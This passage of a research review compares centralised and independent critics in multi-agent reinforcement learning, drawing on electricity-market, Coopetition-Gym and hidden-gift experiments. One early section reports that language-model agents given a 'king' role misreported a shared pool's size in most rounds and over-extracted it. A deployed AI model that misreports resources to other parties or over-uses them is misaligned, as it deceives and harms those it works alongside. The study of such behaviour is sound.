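| King who reports the pool size | 13% | 34% | 81% |

Across the eleven models in the study, the survival rate in the last game was on average 87.3 per cent lower than among equals. In the six-model group, kings misreported the pool in 108 of 115 rounds.

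Collapse often hurt the king as well. GPT-4o-mini agents earned about \$258 each when they had equal power. When one was king, the pool collapsed in the first round and all four together earned about \$42. The king therefore earned far less than an agent in the equal-power group, so this was destructive over-use rather than exploitation.

GPT-4o came closer to exploitation. Its king usually took little until the final round and then took a large share. If the three ordinary agents earned similar amounts, Borah's totals and equality scores imply that the king earned about \$276 and the others about \$226 each. Agents among equals earned \$263 each, so the king gained about \$13 and each of the others lost about \$37.

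Some of the models could identify restraint as the better strategy. In answers to separate questions, the six models chose a sustainable strategy over immediate maximum extraction 92 to 96 per cent of the time. The words "king" and "peasant" do not explain the results either. When Borah replaced them with neutral labels, GPT-4o-mini still exhausted the pool in every run and GPT-4o still preserved it.

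However, these results show how already trained models behave when given power, rather than drift during training. Borah assigned the roles through prompts and the rules of the game, and the models' weights did not change between rounds. In the earlier work in which language models became greedy, reinforcement learning changed their weights. Borah's experiment also provides no comparison of local and centralised critics, because it uses neither.

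### Conditions that accompany drift and restraint

These studies differ in algorithm, number of agents and kind of power. Only the carbon-price study directly compares local and centralised critics among agents in unequal positions.

| Setting | Who had the advantage | Training | What changed | Centralised comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples, one beam | The armed agent | Independent deep Q-learning | It learned to guard a territory | No |
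| Apples, walled regions | The first agent to learn exclusion | Independent deep Q-learning | Inequality grew | No |
| Chicken | Nobody at first | IPPO | Stable dominance emerged | No |
| Day-ahead electricity | Generators over buyers | IPPO and SAC | Prices started high and stayed above the truthful level | No |
| Balancing electricity | Generators over buyers | IPPO and SAC | Bids moved towards cost | No |
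| Local flexibility | Battery companies over the grid operator | IPPO and SAC | Companies created demand for their service | No |
| Power-plant investment | Existing companies over entrants | IPPO and MAPPO | Companies cut investment and became profitable | Yes, with similar results |
| Shared pool of money | The boss or king | None during the game | Dominant agents over-used the pool | No |

Agents drifted towards exclusion or manipulation when they could profit by acting alone and could discover that profit through small changes in behaviour. An armed agent gains by removing one rival from a patch with few apples, and a battery company gains by adding some charging. The affected parties had no effective response, because the excluded agents could not fire back and the grid operator still had to relieve the overloaded line.

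Restraint was more common when an agent quickly lost business if it alone pressed its advantage. Agents also showed restraint when they failed to find profitable strategies that required many agents to change together or one to make a large change. This second kind of restraint is less reliable, because a different starting point or more exploration could lead agents to the profitable strategy.

The electricity markets provide the clearest evidence that the rules matter more than independent learning alone. Using the same main settings, SAC with parameter sharing lowered bids in the balancing market, but in the flexibility market it learned to create congestion that the operator then paid to relieve.

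The hold-up game combines conditions from both groups. A generator in the balancing market loses output as soon as it bids too high, so it can learn restraint from its immediate reward alone. In the hold-up game, a modest cut in contributions immediately increases the strong agent's reward, so to learn restraint, the strong agent has to connect its cuts with the weak agent's later departure.

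## Where centralised critics have and have not improved coordination

The two agents in the hold-up game have a coordination problem as well as a conflict, so a higher return for the weak agent can come from better coordination or from less exploitation.

The weak agent's return $W$ is its share $s$ of the total $T$. When both change, its gain has two parts:

$$\Delta W = s_{\text{old}}\,\Delta T + T_{\text{new}}\,\Delta s.$$

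The part before the plus sign is a gain in coordination, because the weak agent would receive it even if its share stayed the same. The rest is a gain in fairness. In the disputed hold-up table, the weak agent gains 11.8 points under MAPPO, of which only 2.5 come from the larger total and 9.3 from its larger share. In *CoRe-MARL*, although the task was cooperative, service to the worst-served centre rose by a larger percentage than total service, so coordination alone does not explain that improvement either. Most comparisons of centralised and independent learners report only the total.

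### Twenty games and sixteen algorithms

In their May 2026 study, Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms on 20 games under private, integrated and team reward. They ran most combinations seven times and others more often, sometimes ten times or more. The games fall into four groups of five.

- *Interdependence games*, such as the hold-up game, have fixed rules linking the agents' payoffs.
- *Trust games* keep a trust score for each partner, which falls about three times as fast as it rises.
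- *Collective-action games* have four to six agents that contribute to a joint output and can free-ride on each other.
- *Reciprocity games* compare each agent's latest action with its last few, and adjust its partners' rewards accordingly.

When they introduce the algorithms, Pant and Yu write that centralised training helps in interdependence and collective-action games, while independent learners match or beat it in trust and reciprocity games. Their results for agents with integrated reward do not fit this pattern.

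| Games | Best centralised method | Best independent method | Independent return relative to centralised (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | QMIX | ISAC | −4.8% (−6.7 to −2.8) |
| Trust | COMA | ISAC | +7.7% (+2.8 to +13.1) |
| Collective action | MASAC | ISAC | +11.8% (+6.6 to +19.4) |
| Reciprocity | COMA | ISAC | −2.9% (−6.8 to +1.5) |

Centralised methods therefore have a clear lead only in the interdependence games. The difference in the reciprocity games could be due to chance. An appendix reports slightly different averages, with gaps of about 12 per cent in the trust games and 7 per cent in the collective-action games, but the same kind of method leads in each group.

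These comparisons slightly favour centralised methods, because Pant and Yu picked the best of nine centralised methods and the best of seven independent ones after seeing the results. ISAC was the best independent method in all four groups, whereas the best centralised method varied. A designer who had to choose a centralised method in advance could have done much worse than the table suggests.

### One learning rule, two kinds of critic

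Comparing methods that share a learning rule is a fairer test of the critic. ISAC and MASAC both use soft actor-critic, which rewards an agent for varying its actions and reuses old experience many times. ISAC gives each agent a local critic, and MASAC gives it a centralised one. IPPO and MAPPO differ in the same way, but both use PPO. The table gives mean returns in thousands under integrated reward.

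| Games | ISAC (local) | MASAC (centralised) | IPPO (local) | MAPPO (centralised) | Random play | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | 65.4 | 39.7 | 13.5 | 37.5 | 17.6 | 33.1 |
| Trust | 65.5 | 54.8 | not listed | 29.0 | 32.4 | 44.8 |
| Collective action | 1,272 | 1,194 | 38.5 | 89.5 | 56.8 | 611 |
| Reciprocity | 122.3 | 85.6 | 31.5 | 62.1 | 42.7 | 110.1 |

In these two pairs, the effect of a centralised critic depended on the algorithm. With PPO, the centralised version earned two to three times as much as the independent one wherever figures exist for both. With soft actor-critic, the independent version earned more in every group, by 7 to 65 per cent. Testing only one of the algorithms would therefore give a misleading picture of whether centralised critics improve coordination.

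In both pairs, Pant and Yu used different software for the independent and the centralised method, so the critic is not the only difference between them. The software difference cannot easily explain why the two pairs gave opposite results, but it could have affected the size of either gap.

MAPPO did better than IPPO, but IPPO was also a very weak baseline, scoring below random play in all three groups for which it has a figure. MAPPO itself scored below random play in the trust games, and a fixed tit-for-tat policy beat it in every group except interdependence. PPO discards each batch of experience after a few updates, so it may have needed more training than the study's usual million steps.

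In *TrustDilemma-v0*, MAPPO had a lower return with integrated reward than with private reward. Integrated reward adds part of the partner's payoff, which is positive in this game, so the agents almost certainly earned less when each was also rewarded for the other's payoff. Return was lower with integrated reward in only four other combinations of algorithm and game, all in the trust group, and this case was the most extreme.

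Another problem is that QMIX and COMA, the two centralised methods that beat ISAC, may have trained on a team goal. According to *EPyMARL 2.0*, the release notes for a library of multi-agent algorithms, the library's versions of COMA, VDN and QMIX work only when all agents receive a common reward, while IPPO and MAPPO also accept individual rewards. Pant and Yu do not explain how their versions of QMIX and COMA handled the agents' different integrated rewards. If Pant and Yu pooled the rewards, the two methods' lead may reflect the team goal instead of the critic's information. MADDPG, MATD3, M3DDPG, MASAC and MAPPO can all keep the agents' rewards separate, and none beat ISAC in any group.

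### One large game and many failed runs

The average over the five collective-action games depends mostly on one, which is modelled on the volunteers who maintain the Apache web server. That game's returns are so much larger than the others' that it accounts for 87 per cent of ISAC's total.

Three centralised methods, MADDPG and its variants MATD3 and M3DDPG, have no valid result there. Each produced undefined numbers in all 13 runs under integrated reward and all 13 under team reward. Under private reward, only 4 of their 39 runs failed. Pant and Yu then ran 135 shorter tests, which combined the three algorithms with all three rewards and three learning rates for the critic. Every test failed at step 120, including those on private reward, which suggests a numerical fault in how these methods update their critics. MASAC, which also has a centralised critic, trained successfully in the same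 game, so these failures are not evidence that centralised critics in general fail here.

The rankings leave out failed runs, which distorts the comparison. MADDPG's collective-action average of about 152,000 cannot include the Apache game. It is about an eighth of ISAC's overall collective-action average, but ISAC averaged about 206,000 in the other four games, so the real gap is much smaller. MASAC's average leaves out fourteen runs in collective-action games that failed, typically more than 80 per cent of the way through training. Before failing, these runs had returns about five times as high as those of the stable runs.

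In all five collective-action games, ISAC earned 0.6 to 1.3 per cent more than the best policy that always takes the same action. Independent learners can therefore coordinate well without a centralised critic, at least when their rewards include part of each other's payoffs.

Pant and Yu go further and describe this as cooperation above the selfish level, which they put at about 3.5 units per agent out of a possible 50. Their own payoff formula gives a much higher number. Four agents split an output of $25S^{0.7}$ equally, where $S$ is their total contribution, and each unit costs its contributor 1. A selfish agent stops contributing more when

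$$\tfrac{1}{4}\times 25\times 0.7\,S^{-0.3} = 1,$$

which gives a total of about 137, or 34 units each. The trained agents contributed 35 to 45 per cent, which would be 17 to 23 units and well below the selfish level. Under the same formula, they would also have earned far less than agents that contributed everything. The games that Pant and Yu ran therefore probably differ from the published formula, and the claim about selfishness has no reliable baseline.

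### A gift that the recipient cannot see

Total returns can hide what the agents failed to learn. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards use a much smaller task that isolates one act of cooperation. Two agents move around a grid that contains a door for each of them but only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent earns another 1 if both doors open. To earn that extra reward, the agent that uses the key first has to drop it for the other. Malenfant and Richards call the drop a hidden gift because each agent sees only the nine squares around it, so an agent that finds the key usually cannot tell whether its partner left it there.

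The agent that keeps the key earns 0.5 and its partner earns nothing, but both would earn 1.5 if the first agent dropped it. Keeping the key is therefore not exploitation, and the task tests coordination without any incentive to cheat.

Malenfant and Richards trained nine methods, including MAPPO, IPPO, COMA, QMIX and a plain policy gradient with a local critic. All used recurrent networks, which give an agent some memory of earlier steps. They ran each method ten times, for 10,000 episodes in 32 parallel copies of the task. After training, every method opened both doors less often than random agents did. MAPPO and IPPO agents still learned to open their own doors, but COMA and QMIX agents mostly stopped doing so. Malenfant and Richards suspect that shared value estimates caused this, because the agent without a key keeps adding unrewarded experience to the common signal.

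They then made the task easier in two steps. Letting each agent observe whether its door was open and whether it held the key did not help. Giving each agent its most recent action as input helped the plain policy-gradient agents, probably because they could now connect the collective reward with having dropped the key. These agents succeeded far more often than random agents, although results varied a lot between runs. MAPPO, COMA and QMIX still failed.

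Centralised methods clearly failed here on a task they were designed for, but centralisation alone does not explain the failures, because IPPO, an independent learner, also failed, even with its own action history. Malenfant and Richards have no full explanation, but suggest that PPO's clipping may work badly when the reward changes as the partner learns. COMA did worse than the plain policy gradient, which is the closest comparison without clipping, since both follow a policy gradient but only COMA uses a centralised critic. COMA also calculates its advantages differently, however, so the critic's information may not be the reason it did worse.

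The collective reward depends on the partner's policy, which changes between updates. Malenfant and Richards improved the successful agents further by adding a correction term to the gradient that estimates the effect of this change. The simplest version uses the agent's own policy in place of its partner's. Over 26,000 episodes, agents with this version succeeded most consistently. LOLA reached a similar median success rate but was less stable. The correction doesn't require access to the partner, but the designer has to know which part of the reward is individual and which is collective.

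### An employer, a platform and an app store

Besides the hold-up game, three games in the Coopetition-Gym suite have one side that is clearly stronger. They are well suited to testing whether centralised critics protect weak agents, but the published results don't include separate returns for the weak agents and the strong agent.

In Coopetition-Gym's *GiftExchange-v0*, an employer sets a wage and a worker chooses how much effort to make. The employer has an endowment of 100 and a dependence weight of 0.4, while the worker has an endowment of 80 and a dependence weight of 0.7. The worker cannot leave, but reciprocity is supposed to protect it. According to the documentation, fair wages elicit effort and unfair wages trigger shirking.

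The reward formula provides little of that protection. At each step it adds the following to the worker's reward, where $T$ is the worker's trust and $\bar a$ is the employer's average wage over the last three steps:

$$1.2\,T\,(1 + 0.8\times 0.7)\times 0.70\times\tanh(a_{\text{wage}} - \bar a).$$

This term does not include the worker's own effort. A pay cut lowers the worker's reward whether or not it responds, so the term gives it no direct reason to shirk. The term is also small, at most about 1.3 points a step, compared with the 80 the worker keeps by doing nothing. If the employer cuts the wage and holds it at the new level, the penalty disappears after three steps, because the low wage has become the average. Distrust weakens the penalty further. The worker could still learn to withhold effort to influence later wages, but it would have to discover that strategy through the employer's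 responses.

Pant and Yu do not print returns for this game. The only result specific to it is that three runs of M3DDPG failed numerically.

Coopetition-Gym's *PlatformEcosystem-v0* has one platform with an endowment of 150 and, by default, four developers with 80 each. The platform's reward includes a quarter of each developer's payoff, and each developer's reward includes three quarters of the platform's. The developers can leave only as a group. The game ends if their average trust in the platform, which starts at 0.60, falls below 0.15. A single developer cannot trigger this, because the average would still be 0.45 if only that developer's trust fell to zero. But the platform makes one contribution that affects every developer's trust, and under the suite's general trust rule, four clear shortfalls in a row would reduce the average to about 0.12 and end the game.

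Some centralised learners seem to have ended it this way. When Pant and Yu added more runs, the average returns of MADDPG, MATD3, M3DDPG and LOLA fell by 59 to 93 per cent from their averages over the original seven. The returns formed one cluster between about 2,500 and 3,400 and another between 42,000 and 117,000. A statistical test confirmed the two clusters for MADDPG and MATD3 but not for M3DDPG. Pant and Yu do not say what happened in the low-return runs. Under the documented payoffs, the five agents together earn about 770 a step when each contributes its baseline amount, so they would earn a total of around 3,000 in only a few steps. The simplest explanation is that the platform drove the developers away almost immediately.

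If so, the platform learned to keep its developers in some runs but not in others, even though its centralised critic had access to everyone's observations and the platform lost nearly all of its return when developers left. LOLA, which this study counts as an independent learner, had the same drop in returns, so the problem is not limited to centralised methods.

The third game, Coopetition-Gym's *AppleAppStore-v0*, covers 66 quarters of Apple's relationship with developers from 2008 to 2024. Its agents are Apple, a top developer and a marginal developer. Pant and Yu compare the best independent method with the best centralised one under each reward.

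| Reward | Independent return relative to centralised |
|---|---|
| Private | +8.1% |
| Integrated | −1.7% |
| Team | −3.5% |

In 11 of the 20 games, the leading kind of method changed when the agents switched from private reward to integrated reward, which gives them a stake in each other's payoffs. In 9 of those 11, the lead passed from independent learners to centralised methods. This counts against the claim that a centralised critic restrains a selfish strong agent, because that agent trains on private reward, where independent learners were often ahead. But the App Store figures have no confidence intervals, and the total return for all three agents could rise while the marginal developer's return falls.

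### Does a centralised critic make agents take less?

Pant and Yu also tested for exploitation directly by having one agent change its behaviour partway through a game while the others kept contributing half of their endowments. In 504 tests, the agent stopped contributing altogether. It never gained at the others' expense, and Pant and Yu conclude that the games block this kind of exploitation.

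In games with the suite's standard payoff, though, an agent that contributes nothing hurts itself even if its partners never notice. With an endowment of 100, it saves 50 units but loses $20\ln 51$, or about 79, from its own production. A moderate cut is more profitable, as the hold-up game shows, but these tests did not include one. A gradual reduction, which passes through moderate levels on its way to zero, produced some exploitation in 6 of the 20 games, with a gain of at most 0.41 per cent. Like the suite's other audit test, these tests used fixed actions, so they cannot be used to compare critics.

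A small extension of the Samsung–Sony game comes closer to a real test. Each company chooses how much to contribute and also an appropriation level $p_i$ between 0 and 1, the effort it puts into taking value from the partnership. A company gains $\eta p_i g$ by appropriating, where $g$ is the joint value, but the average appropriation $\bar p$ reduces the value the two companies share to $g(1-\beta\bar p)$. This separates taking value from failing to contribute, which the main study's single action cannot do.

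Within a single step, moving from no appropriation to full appropriation gains a company $\eta g$ and lowers the shared value by $\beta g/2$. If the two bargaining shares add up to 1, the company bears less than all of that loss, even with integrated reward. Full appropriation is therefore profitable within that step whenever $\eta$ is greater than $\beta/2$.

Pant and Yu trained ISAC and IPPO in 25 combinations of $\eta$ and $\beta$, with 30 runs of each method per combination. ISAC generally took more when taking was more profitable. With $\eta = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.3$, it took about 0.42 on average. IPPO took nothing in most combinations. At $\eta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.3$, where taking is far more profitable than not taking, most IPPO runs still ended at zero, even when Pant and Yu raised the bonus for varied actions to 20 times its default.

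Pant and Yu describe the apparent fairness of IPPO's agents here as a failure to explore, and the payoffs support them. The agents missed a profitable action that a better learner found, rather than learning that taking was harmful. Researchers who used IPPO as their only independent learner would have concluded that independent learning prevents exploitation, which is the opposite of the conclusion in the hold-up documentation about the same algorithm.

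To check the result with centralised critics, Pant and Yu ran MADDPG 30 times at $\eta = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.6$. Its appropriation was within two standard deviations of ISAC's, so a moderate difference is still possible, and the two methods also have different learning rules. They did not run MAPPO, and they report average appropriation without saying whether Samsung or Sony took more. But in the suite's only experiment that measures taking separately from contributing under both kinds of critic, Pant and Yu found no sign that agents with centralised critics took less.
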